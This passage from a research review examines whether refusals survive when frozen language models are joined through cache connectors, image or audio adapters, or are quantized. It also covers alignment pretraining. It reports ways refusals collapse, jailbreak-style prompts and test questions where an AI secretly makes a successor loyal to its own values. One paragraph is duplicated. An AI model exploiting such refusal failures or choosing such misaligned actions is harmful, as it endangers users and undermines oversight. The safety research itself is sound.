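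The comparison is imperfect because, on Qwen and Llama, the regression used 16 of the sender's layers when fitted on chat but only eight when fitted on web pages. Baser and colleagues also compared the texts with the number of layers held equal, and the choice of text mattered far more than the number of layers, but for this comparison they used prompts designed to get around refusals.

### How a good fit can lose refusals

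R² pools the error over all directions in which the keys or values vary. If one direction accounts for 0.5% of the variance, a connector can lose it entirely and R² will fall by only 0.005. Refusal may depend on such a low-variance direction. Educational web pages also contain few requests that a model should refuse, so the regression has little data on how the sender's representation of a harmful request corresponds to the receiver's.

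Small errors in a cache can remove refusals even when no second model is involved. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, kept models' weights fixed but stored their caches with fewer bits per number, which saves memory but introduces rounding errors. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the AdvBench requests it had refused at full precision, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1 became much worse at predicting text but lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Across eleven models, the precision at which refusals collapsed ranged from 6 bits to 2.

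Xu and colleagues explain this with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the strength of a signal divided by the strength of the error:

SNR_refusal = α · SNR_all

Here α is the average signal strength in the directions that matter for refusal, divided by the average over all directions. If α is 0.01, evenly spread noise that is barely noticeable overall is a hundred times more serious for refusals. A connector's errors are not evenly spread, so the formula does not apply to them directly. Xu and colleagues' main measure also counts only lost refusals, so it could not reveal a change like the falls on Llama.

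Where a connector's errors fall can matter more than their total size. Across twelve combinations of sender and receiver, Heo and colleagues found a correlation of −0.20 between R² for keys and the share of accuracy that the receiver kept on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Their Llama and Ministral connectors both reached an R² of 0.84, but when the larger model was the sender, the Ministral receiver kept 93% of its accuracy and the Llama receiver 37%. The similarity between the receiver's attention output and that of the native run was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.57, just short of the usual threshold for significance with twelve cases. The receiver's queries are sensitive only to certain directions in the keys, so errors in other directions do little harm.

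### Fidelity to the native run

A more direct test asks whether the receiver makes the same predictions as it does natively. Yun, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a connector called HeteroFold with this in mind. It first matches the averages and correlations of the receiver's own keys and values, then learns a small correction that brings the receiver's attention closer to the native run. The fitting uses no correct answers. Yun and colleagues joined Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-14B in all six directions and gave them 2,086 reading-comprehension questions. If p_N is the receiver's native distribution over the next token and p_T its distribution with the transferred cache, their main measure is the median over questions of

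D_KL(p_N ‖ p_T)

They also counted how often both runs chose the same answer, right or wrong, and compared the runs' attention weights. HeteroFold stayed closer to the native run than Heo and colleagues' regression did on all three measures, although the regression had reproduced the cache itself with less error on another set of questions.

A receiver can become more accurate while departing from its native behavior. With a cache from Ministral-3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B scored 90.4% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 82.8% natively. The cache evidently carried over the stronger sender's understanding of the questions. This change helps on a science exam, but a change of the same size on a harmful request could mean that the receiver fails to refuse.

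Yun and colleagues also asked the Llama receiver to restate 100 mathematics questions. It reproduced all 100 word for word when it had read them itself, but 16 when it had received them only through the cache. A receiver that has only an approximate version of a request may misjudge whether to refuse it.

To test longer answers, they replayed the receiver's native solutions to GSM8K problems token by token and compared the predictions at each step. The divergence did not build up and was generally smaller at later tokens. This is encouraging for long calculations but less so for refusals, which depend heavily on the first few tokens. Replaying a fixed solution also keeps both runs on the same words, so it can't show where a different opening would have led.

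A small KL divergence on a prompt limits how much the model's output probabilities can differ on that prompt. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(D_KL/2). If the divergence at the first token is 0.02, the probability that the answer opens with a refusal can't change by more than 0.1. A small median divergence doesn't guarantee this for every question tested, let alone for harmful requests. Half of the tested questions may have a larger divergence. *SAFE-KV* (2026), which studies reusing cached documents, applies a stricter standard by comparing the answer with the one the model gives after reading that exact prompt in full.

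Yun and colleagues did not test refusals, so it is unknown whether their closer imitation of the receiver's internal state would preserve them. Baser and colleagues' regressions matched the published quality of fit, with an R² for keys between 0.77 and 0.94 on the fitting text. But their effects on harmful compliance ranged from a fall of 15.8 points to a rise of 10.0, so a builder could not have relied on the fit to preserve refusals, or even to predict whether harmful compliance would rise or fall.

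## Images and sound fed into language models

Connectors between two language models are recent, but developers have attached image encoders to language models in much the same way since at least 2021. Researchers have therefore run many more safety tests on the image systems. In most of those tests, however, the language model did not stay frozen.

In the usual design, an encoder E turns an image into a series of vectors, one for each patch of the image, and a projector P converts each vector into a soft token. The language model f reads these tokens together with the question:

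p(answer | image, question) = f(answer | [P(E(image)); emb(question)])

where emb stands for the model's ordinary word embeddings. The encoder is the sender, the projector is the connector, and the language model is the receiver.

### Two training stages and a confound

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, used the training method of LLaVA, a widely used open vision-language model. In the first stage, they trained only the connector, called the projector. In the second, called visual instruction tuning, they kept the image encoder frozen and trained the language model along with the connector. If a system trained this way refuses less often, the cause may be the connector, the language model's new weights, or both. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* that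 developers usually update the encoder and the language model together, so most current systems have this problem.

Lee, Kim and colleagues trained a vision-language model from LLaMA-2-Chat-7B after removing unsafe text and images from the training data. The model still complied with 54.4% of harmful text-only requests, up from 10.4% before training. The connector was not used for these requests because they had no image, so the whole rise must come from tuning the language model. Its average score on seven tests of general skills stayed at 51.4%, but its refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts fell from 68.0% to 19.6%, so it had become less cautious in general. The model complied with 96.2% of harmful requests that included images, but these were different requests, some with harmful words inside the picture, so the difference between 54.4% and 96.2% does not measure the connector's share.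 *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) also found that visual instruction tuning damages a language model's guardrails.

Lee, Kim and colleagues then compared the hidden states of the original and adapted language models on harmful questions. The cosine similarity was close to 1 in the early layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in deeper layers. Earlier research had identified layers 6 to 14 as important for recognising and declining malicious requests. In a further experiment, the team froze only these layers during the second stage:

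| Layers frozen in the second stage | Harmful compliance, text only (%) | Harmful compliance, with images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 97.3 |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3 | 98.4 |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3 | 91.5 |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6 | 97.9 |

Freezing the safety-relevant layers preserved some refusals of written requests but very few refusals of requests with images. One explanation is that LLaMA-2's safety training never covered images, so there was little to preserve. But the other layers still changed, so the experiment does not show how a fully frozen language model would have responded.

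### The same weights with and without an image

Comparing a finished system with itself avoids part of the confound. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave three models 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless image that was not needed to answer the request. They then replaced the image with a blank one, added noise to it, described it in words, or left it out. The table gives harmful compliance in percent.

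| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with original image | 61.5 | 31.8 | 57.1 |
| Request with blank image | 56.9 | 38.5 | 52.4 |
| Request with noisy image | 57.2 | 32.9 | 55.3 |
| Request with written caption | 5.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Request alone | 1.9 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

The weights are the same in every row of a column, so the input must cause the difference. A blank image had about as much effect as a real one, but describing the image in words had little effect.

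Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the hidden state at the last input token. In all three models, the states for inputs with images formed a separate cluster from the states for text. They describe the state for a request x with an image as

h(x, img) = h*(x, img) + α[h(x, img′) − h(x)]

where h* is the state the model would ideally have, img′ is a meaningless image, and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the shift. Subtracting an estimate of this shift while the model ran brought harmful compliance in the 7B model down from 61.5% to between 3% and 6%, which suggests that the shift causes much of the loss.

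It is less clear why the shift weakens refusals. Liu and colleagues attribute this to safety training that covered only the region of hidden states that text produces. But LLaVA's language model had also gone through visual instruction tuning, in which nearly every image comes with a helpful answer, so it could have learned to treat an image as a cue to answer. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and only the first would apply to a frozen receiver.

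The low compliance rates for text also depend on the prompts used. On 330 jailbreak prompts, LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 12.7% as text and 23.9% with a blank image, a much smaller gap. Lee, Kim and colleagues measured 58.7% for the same model on their own text-only requests, most of them jailbreaks, compared with 11.6% for Vicuna, the language model it was built from. So the tuned model still refused plain harmful requests in text but had lost much of its resistance to jailbreaks.

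Some evidence suggests that the gap between image and text states appears before the language model's weights change. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found the gap already present after the first training stage. Across models, its size at that point correlated at 0.78 with harmful compliance after instruction tuning. In the LLaVA recipe, the language model is still frozen during that stage, so a connector alone can produce the gap. However, the safety tests came after the second stage, because models do not answer meaningfully before it.

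### A blank image can also make a model stricter

The 2024 experiments used only harmful requests and tested only a few related models. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They ran five of the models with reasoning mode both on and off, which made 22 settings. They used 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, with and without a plain white image.

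If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, two numbers from signal detection theory summarise its behaviour:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The separation d′ measures how well refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and the threshold c is lower when the model refuses more readily. In one LLaVA model, a blank image reduced H from 61.8% to 29.3% and F from 20.9% to 4.8%. The threshold rose from 0.25 to 1.10 while the separation stayed at about 1.1, so the model distinguished the two kinds of request about as well as before but refused far fewer of both.

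The threshold moved clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, becoming stricter in ten and looser in seven. The table shows refusal rates in percent for some of these settings.

| Model | Harmless, text only | Harmless, blank image | Harmful, text only | Harmful, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 40.0 | 74.1 | 90.1 | 96.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 50.3 | 77.6 | 96.9 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.8 | 27.8 | 97.5 | 93.4 |
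| LLaVA-1.5-7B, with safety data | 56.8 | 71.9 | 87.2 | 95.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, without safety data | 20.9 | 4.8 | 61.8 | 29.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 48.2 | 23.8 |

The architecture evidently does not determine whether an image makes a model looser or stricter. The two LLaVA models share a design but had different training data, and the image shifted them in opposite directions. The same holds for the two 8-billion-weight Qwen models. InternVL3.5-8B became looser with reasoning off and slightly stricter with it on, even though its weights were the same. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the direction in any given model.

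An ordinary photograph moved the threshold about as far as the blank image did, and the two shifts had a correlation of 0.97 across settings. In 15 settings, the image had a clear effect and could be compared with neutral text of the same length. The text did not reproduce the shift in 11 of these. In the other four, length alone could explain the image's effect.

Zhang and colleagues also traced how the image affects the answer. In 19 settings, the image came after the request. Because a language model reads from left to right, the hidden states at the request's tokens were identical with and without the image, yet the threshold still moved clearly in 14 of these settings. In MiMo-VL-7B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 93.9% to 67.9% with the image, then rose to 96.0% when later tokens could not attend to it. The image can therefore affect the answer without changing how the model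 reads the request.

In Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the average change that the image makes to the hidden state at the last input token, halfway up the layers, can be written as a vector. Adding this vector to 100 harmless text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it from the same requests with an image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random vectors of the same length had no clear effect. This is good evidence that adding a constant vector, with no information about the request, can change how often the model refuses. A trained connector between two language models might change refusals in the same way.

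#### Does the text or the image decide?

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The team gave ten models 472 harmful requests under eight conditions, including no image, a blank image, a harmless photograph and a harmful picture. Five models refused more than 90% of the requests under every condition, and the team concluded that refusal depends primarily on the text. Zhang and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect.

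The measurements agree well on harmful requests. With a blank image, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals rose from 97.0% to 98.5% in Li and colleagues' test and from 96.9% to 98.5% in Zhang and colleagues'. The studies disagree mostly because they used different harmless requests. Li and colleagues used ordinary ones, and no model refused more than 6.1% of these as text, while Zhang and colleagues chose ones that sound risky. Both results make sense if the text determines how far a request is from the refusal threshold and the image moves that threshold, since this would change the outcome only for borderline requests.

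Li and colleagues also searched for individual neurons (single numbers computed inside a layer) that cause refusals. For written requests, they found an average of 88 per model, less than 0.01% of all neurons. Replacing these neurons' values with their averages on safe requests lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. When they repeated the search using harmful images and a neutral question, they found zero to nine neurons per model, and these had no consistent effect on refusals. With the same question, the models refused 10 to 93% of harmful images but 62 to 100% of images that contained the harmful request in words. Refusal seems to depend largely on mechanisms the models learned from text, and images activate these mechanisms most reliably when they contain text.

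Six of the ten models were made by adding an image encoder to an existing language model, and the other four were trained on images from the start. The contrast between text and images appeared in both groups, so adding the encoder later cannot be its only cause.

### Hazards that a model sees and misses

Refusals could fail because the connector loses the dangerous content. To test this in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that is red in one and green in the other. Both images in a pair come with the same request, such as asking whether it is all right to cross. Three models judged whether each combination of image and request was safe and answered a factual question about the edited region.

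The models answered the factual question correctly for both images in 48 to 51 of the 60 pairs, but judged the safety of both images correctly in only 15 to 28. They judged an unsafe image safe in 78 cases. In 61 of these they had identified the hazard, so the information had come through the connector but the language model did not use it.

To find where it was lost, the team copied hidden states from the run with the safe image into the run with the unsafe one, layer by layer, and measured

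R = (P̃ᵤ − Pᵤ) / (Pₛ − Pᵤ)

where Pₛ and Pᵤ are the probabilities of the verdict "safe" for the two images, and P̃ᵤ is the probability for the unsafe image after copying. R is 1 if the copied state restores the safe verdict completely. In early layers, the edited region of the image had the most influence. In middle layers it was the text after the image, and in late layers the final input token. When a model saw a hazard but missed it, the information had failed to pass from the image to the text after it. Strengthening attention at this step recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards.

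A single direction in the hidden state controlled the safety verdict for both images and text. A direction calculated from pairs of images changed the verdicts on pairs of text requests that differed in one word, and a direction calculated from the text pairs changed the verdicts on the images. This is encouraging for builders, because the safety mechanism that already exists for text can also work on information from a new source, provided the information reaches it. Success on factual questions does not show that it will. The models were also told to judge safety, which is easier than noticing a danger unprompted while doing something else.

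### Freezing the encoder instead of the language model

In some audio systems, only the sender (the audio encoder) is frozen. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, took three already trained audio models, kept their encoders frozen, and fine-tuned their language models with LoRA on harmless spoken questions. They compared training on a random quarter of the questions with training on the quarter most similar to harmful requests, judged either by meaning or by the model's own encoder. The table shows the percentage of harmful spoken AdvBench requests that the models complied with.

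| Model | Before tuning | Random quarter | Closest in meaning | Closest by own encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 5.4 | 87.1 | 58.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 30.1 |

The frozen encoder sent the same signals before and after tuning, so the damage came from the language model. This supports freezing the language model too, and shows that freezing the encoder alone does not guarantee that the whole system stays safe. The first column shows that models can be good at refusing spoken requests before further tuning.

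Roh and colleagues repeated the tuning with written transcripts of the questions closest in meaning. Audio Flamingo 3's rate of harmful compliance was 2.1% after tuning on the transcripts, compared with 20.2% after tuning on the recordings. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was higher with the transcripts (16.4%) than with the recordings (9.4%). The same words can therefore have different effects depending on whether they arrive as text or through a connector, and the effect differs between models.

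In both models, audio tuning weakened the refusal signal in the late layers of the language model. Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harmful requests but stop refusing them, much as Cao and colleagues found in text models. The evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni is weak, because Roh and colleagues calculated its refusal direction from 519 refusals and a single harmful answer.

 For Qwen2.5-Omni this evidence is thin, because they calculated the refusal direction from 519 refusals and a single harmful answer.

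### Systems in which only the connector was trained

The closest match to a composed system is a multimodal model whose language model stayed frozen during training. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested two that fit or nearly fit this description. DeSTA2.5 feeds a frozen Llama 3.1 a transcript of the speech and the output of a small attention network. Ultravox v0.4.1 connects a speech encoder to Llama 3.1 through an adapter. Its developer, fixie-ai, states on the model card for the 70-billion-weight version that it trained only the adapter and kept the encoder and Llama frozen. The developer's card for an earlier eight-billion-weight version describes the same method.

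Ultravox's connector is trained with an unusual objective, which is to make Llama's output probabilities for a spoken input match those for the same input as text. State-matching connectors are similar, but they match the model's internal state instead of its output. If the training data include a request that Llama refuses when it is written, the objective favours refusing it when it is spoken too.

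DeSTA2.5 refused 87% of harmful spoken requests and Ultravox 83%, so a frozen language model can keep refusing much of what reaches it through a connector. Foo and Lee give no refusal rate for the same requests as text, which makes it harder to tell whether either system refuses less often when requests are spoken. Llama-3.1-8B on its own complied with 7% of harmful requests in Asif and Amiri's experiments and 30% in Baser and colleagues', so the missing text refusal rate could be higher or lower than Ultravox's 83%. DeSTA2.5's refusals may also be due to the transcript. *VoiceBench* (2024) makes the needed comparison by giving voice assistants the same harmful requests as speech and as text and counting refusals.

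Foo and Lee also left out a sixth audio model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost nothing. The refusal rates of the remaining five are therefore weak evidence about audio models in general.

Their main experiment asked where refusals depend on a particular direction. They measured the model's leaning at the first token of its answer by

G = log Σ_R exp(z_t) − log Σ_C exp(z_t)

where z_t is the model's score for token t, R is a set of words that open refusals, and C a set that open compliant answers. Removing the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests at layer 20 of the language model lowered G by 7.69 in Ultravox and 6.03 in DeSTA2.5. Removing the corresponding direction at the connector changed it by +0.40 and −0.07. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction calculated from text alone had 99% of the effect of one calculated from speech. The spoken requests evidently drew on the refusal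 mechanism that the language model already had for text.

These results do not show that the connector is harmless. Foo and Lee tested only a few directions at its output, and blanking the encoder's signal altogether lowered G by 4.7 in Qwen2.5-Omni. A shift in G may also leave the answer unchanged. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's.

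#### A connector that switched off reasoning

In the clearest case of a connector suppressing a trained behaviour in a frozen model, the language model GLM-5.2 largely stopped reasoning before it answered. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues joined the frozen model, which has 743 billion weights, to a frozen image encoder through a projector with about 50 million. They first trained the projector on 131,072 conversations about images in which the space for reasoning before each answer was empty, and this suppressed the model's usual reasoning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems shown as pictures brought the reasoning back, again by changing only the projector.

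So a very small connector can turn a behaviour of a very large frozen model off and on again. The parallel with refusals is limited, because the training conversations explicitly demonstrated answers without reasoning, and a quarter of the later reward was for reasoning. Training a connector on harmless tasks involves no demonstrations of harmful compliance, so any effect on refusals must be indirect.

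The same system also behaved badly on inputs unlike its training data, which contained one image per conversation. On questions with several images, 44.5% of its responses contained no usable answer, compared with 1.7% on the same questions without the images.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues also measured how similar image and text states were in this frozen model. At the input, the average image token and the average text token were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.02. The similarity rose to 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77, so a frozen language model can bring non-text inputs much closer to text as it processes them. But the two averages could still differ along the direction that matters for refusal, and the team's benchmarks measured visual skill rather than refusal.

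### What carries over to two language models

In Huzaifa and colleagues' systems, the receiver reads the request as text and gets soft tokens alongside it, much as a vision-language model gets a written request and a picture. In Baser and colleagues' systems, the request arrives only through the connector, like speech in Ultravox. The blank-image experiments are therefore most relevant to the first design, and the audio experiments to the second.

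For the first design, the blank-image results agree with Huzaifa and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar vectors alone do not weaken refusals. Blank images made some models stricter and others looser, and the results for the two LLaVA models suggest that the direction of the change depends on training.

The mismatch between sender and receiver also occurs when both are language models. To give their projectors a starting point, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues fitted a linear map with a constant offset from the word embeddings of one language model, Kimi, to those of several Qwen3 models. Even for words in both vocabularies, the best map left an error of 77 to 89% of the embeddings' total squared length. Another language model's states may match a receiver's nearly as poorly as an image encoder's do.

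Unlike an image encoder, a language model used as the sender can have safety training and can plan a harmful task. Its hidden states might therefore carry a warning that strengthens the receiver's refusal, or the beginnings of a plan that weakens it. Results with blank images can't be used to predict which will happen.

The size of the effects is the finding that applies least to frozen language models. Figures such as 96.2% harmful compliance come from systems whose language models had changed, often tested with images designed to defeat refusals, so they would probably overstate the risk from a connector alone. Systems like Ultravox and the GLM-5.2 model allow a cleaner measurement because they work well with an unchanged language model. Giving one of them the same harmful text requests with and without a blank image or silent recording would show how much the connector alone changes its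 responses.

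## Whether alignment from pretraining is sturdier than alignment added later

Armstrong and colleagues wrote of alignment "established during pretraining", but the five models they joined had also been instruction-tuned. The receivers that lost refusals in the experiments of Huzaifa and colleagues and of Baser and colleagues had been instruction-tuned too. Those losses may therefore be poor evidence about dispositions that a model acquires during pretraining.

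Freezing preserves all of a model's weights, whether they were set in pretraining or later, so it doesn't favour either kind of alignment. If alignment from pretraining survives composition better, it must be because of how the weights produce the behaviour. For instance, more of the model's computations might contribute to a refusal learned in pretraining, so a connector would have to disturb more of them to prevent it.

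Alignment from pretraining may be sturdier than alignment added later. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues, who found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. If so, safety training added at the end would be the easiest part to undo.

### What a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues asked whether the text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves when it acts as an AI. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better and longer text, a final stage called midtraining. The four main versions differed in their material about AI:

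- The unfiltered version kept whatever the web text contained.
- For the filtered version, a keyword list removed documents about AI and documents that showed intelligent machines or other non-human minds behaving badly. This took out 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and other documents from the same collection filled the gap.
- A third version added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI in a high-stakes situation chooses the misaligned action.
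- A fourth added the same amount of text in which the AI chooses the aligned action.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own values. Tice and colleagues had a language model write the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, so the textbook questions tested whether the effect generalised. All four versions then received the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

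| Text about AI in the training data | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| More misaligned AI | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| More aligned AI | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

After identical post-training, the model pretrained on more text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The gap was about as large on the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorised answers. These tests used a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. With the prompt "You are an AI assistant", the rates were 12% and 41%.

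In the third row, reading more about misaligned AI made the model worse at first, but after post-training it did better than the unfiltered model. This complicates the idea that pretraining sets a model's alignment and later training leaves it in place. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. Timing also mattered. When they added the misalignment documents only during midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of training after it, the post-trained models ended at 42 to 43%, well above the baseline. They trained one model per condition, so some of these differences could be chance.

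Two other results limit what the experiment shows about pretraining itself. Adding aligned documents only in the last billion tokens gave 9.4% after post-training, as good as spreading ten times as many throughout training. OLMo-2 7B, an open model trained without this method, scored 7.7%. Tice and colleagues' post-training mostly targeted misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic content, and barely addressed the problems in their questions. Better-targeted post-training might have closed much of the gap.

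They also trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless Python problems and multiple-choice questions. The aligned model kept its low score, and the unfiltered model's score also stayed about the same. So the effect of the pretraining data lasted, but the experiment can't show that it is sturdier than alignment from post-training, since neither eroded.

### When later training pulls the other way

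OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same synthetic documents to train a model similar to o4-mini, followed by reasoning training with no safety component. On the questions by Tice and colleagues, the model given aligned documents still did best and the one given misaligned documents worst, though the differences were smaller. In conversations less closely related to the documents, these two models usually scored alike, and both did at least as well as a model given neither set. When the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly. A builder who joins such models for agentic work may have little extra alignment to preserve.

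*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct conflict, using a game about trading ships. The researchers first trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for assigning crews fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second version, fine-tuned with 164 of the examples favouring price over the charter, followed it 13% of the time. In ordinary chat, both versions still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the difference.

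The kind of fine-tuning also mattered. In another model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points over a control after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Huzaifa and colleagues' connectors showed the opposite pattern, with reinforcement learning the gentler method. Refusals and a preference between two ways of doing a task are different properties, so a training method that preserves one may not preserve the other.

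### Refusals learned in pretraining

The evidence for sturdier refusals comes mainly from a model called SafeLM. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and changed the training data in several steps. They rewrote moderately harmful documents to explain the risks, and turned the worst into dialogues in which someone refuses a request, or into educational texts about why it is wrong. All versions then received the same instruction and safety tuning, and at that point all of them refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared after further fine-tuning on GSM8K:

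| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance after fine-tuning on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8 |
| Safest documents and rewritten harmful ones | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0 |

Filtering alone made matters worse. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. The largest gains came from examples of refusals and reasons to refuse, which are much like what safety training provides later.

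Maini and colleagues also made a comparison that bears more directly on timing. They marked harmful passages with a special tag, intended for use with a procedure that discards continuations likely to lead to the tag. When they included the tags in the pretraining data, harmful compliance after the same fine-tuning was about 8%. When they added the tags only during instruction tuning, it was about 30%. But pretraining also included far more tagged text, so the difference could be due to the timing, the amount of tagged text, or both.

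Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, kept the safety methods fixed and varied when in pretraining they were introduced. Starting earlier was not always better. With ordinary text generation, the models that best withstood later fine-tuning were those trained on safety data starting about 20% of the way through pretraining. Starting at the beginning gave the best results only with the procedure that uses the tags. Starting early also made harmful and harmless text easier to tell apart in the model's hidden states, mainly when the data included tags. This separation does not by itself show that alignment is spread deep through the model, because Cao and colleagues found near-perfect separation of this kind in models that had stopped refusing.

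### Passing the property to another model

If refusals from pretraining were sturdy only because of when the model learned them, no other model could acquire the same sturdiness afterwards. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, found that another model could acquire some of it. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. SafeLM was the teacher, and the student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same architecture with ordinary pretraining. The student wrote its own answers ŷ to prompts x from SafeLM's safety data, and training minimised

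Σ_l D_KL( p_l ‖ q_l )

where p_l and q_l are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token after the first l − 1 tokens of ŷ. The teacher thus corrects the student in the situations that the student's own answers lead to. A second term in the loss preserved the student's general skills.

| Model | Harmful compliance before GSM8K fine-tuning (%) | After (%) | Average accuracy on four skill tests (%) |
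|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM-1.7B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, ordinary safety training | 2.6 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, distilled from SafeLM on its own answers | 0.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, distilled from SafeLM on the teacher's answers | 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, distilled on its own answers from a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.8 | 15.8 | 48.1 |

A teacher with ordinary safety training passed on no extra sturdiness, so the source of the teacher's safety mattered. But the student in the third row learned from SafeLM only after ordinary pretraining, and it still withstood fine-tuning much better than the model in the second row. The sturdiness of alignment evidently depends on what a model learns and how, as well as when.

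SafeLM may comply less than SmolLM2 partly because it is less capable. It scored 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Maini and colleagues found no such loss of skill when they compared their safety-pretrained models with models trained on ordinary data in the same setup, so the two models that Shang and colleagues compared probably differ in more than safety data. Low capability cannot explain the distilled student's result, however, because the student is as accurate as the second model.

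The models also had different compliance rates before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the odds of complying about fivefold for SafeLM and about sixfold for the ordinary model. By that measure, SafeLM looks barely sturdier, and most of its advantage existed before fine-tuning. The fivefold figure is based on only a handful of compliant answers, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. For a user, a compliance rate of 0.8% is still much better than 14.2%.

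Transfer to a different family of models was weaker. After fine-tuning, distilled versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B complied with 11.6% and 11.9% of harmful requests, against 18.7% and 16.7% with ordinary safety training. The advantage also shrank when the fine-tuning data contained harmful answers. When 10% of the data was harmful, the distilled SmolLM2 complied with 51% of requests in a separate test and the ordinary one with 57%. At 20% and above, the two complied at similar rates. SafeLM itself was more robust, complying with 23% of requests when 20% of the data was harmful. Distillation therefore passed on only part of SafeLM's robustness, and the part most easily lost was resistance to training that deliberately works against refusals.

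### From further training to composition

Nearly all of these experiments test whether alignment survives further training of the weights. A model could stay aligned through such training and still stop refusing harmful requests when a connector is attached, because the connector changes only the model's input.

Ordinary safety training mostly shapes the first few words of an answer, and Huzaifa and colleagues' supervised connectors made their receiver much less likely to open with a refusal. Alignment from pretraining could still help if it made a model's caution independent of those first words, because the model could then stop later in the answer.

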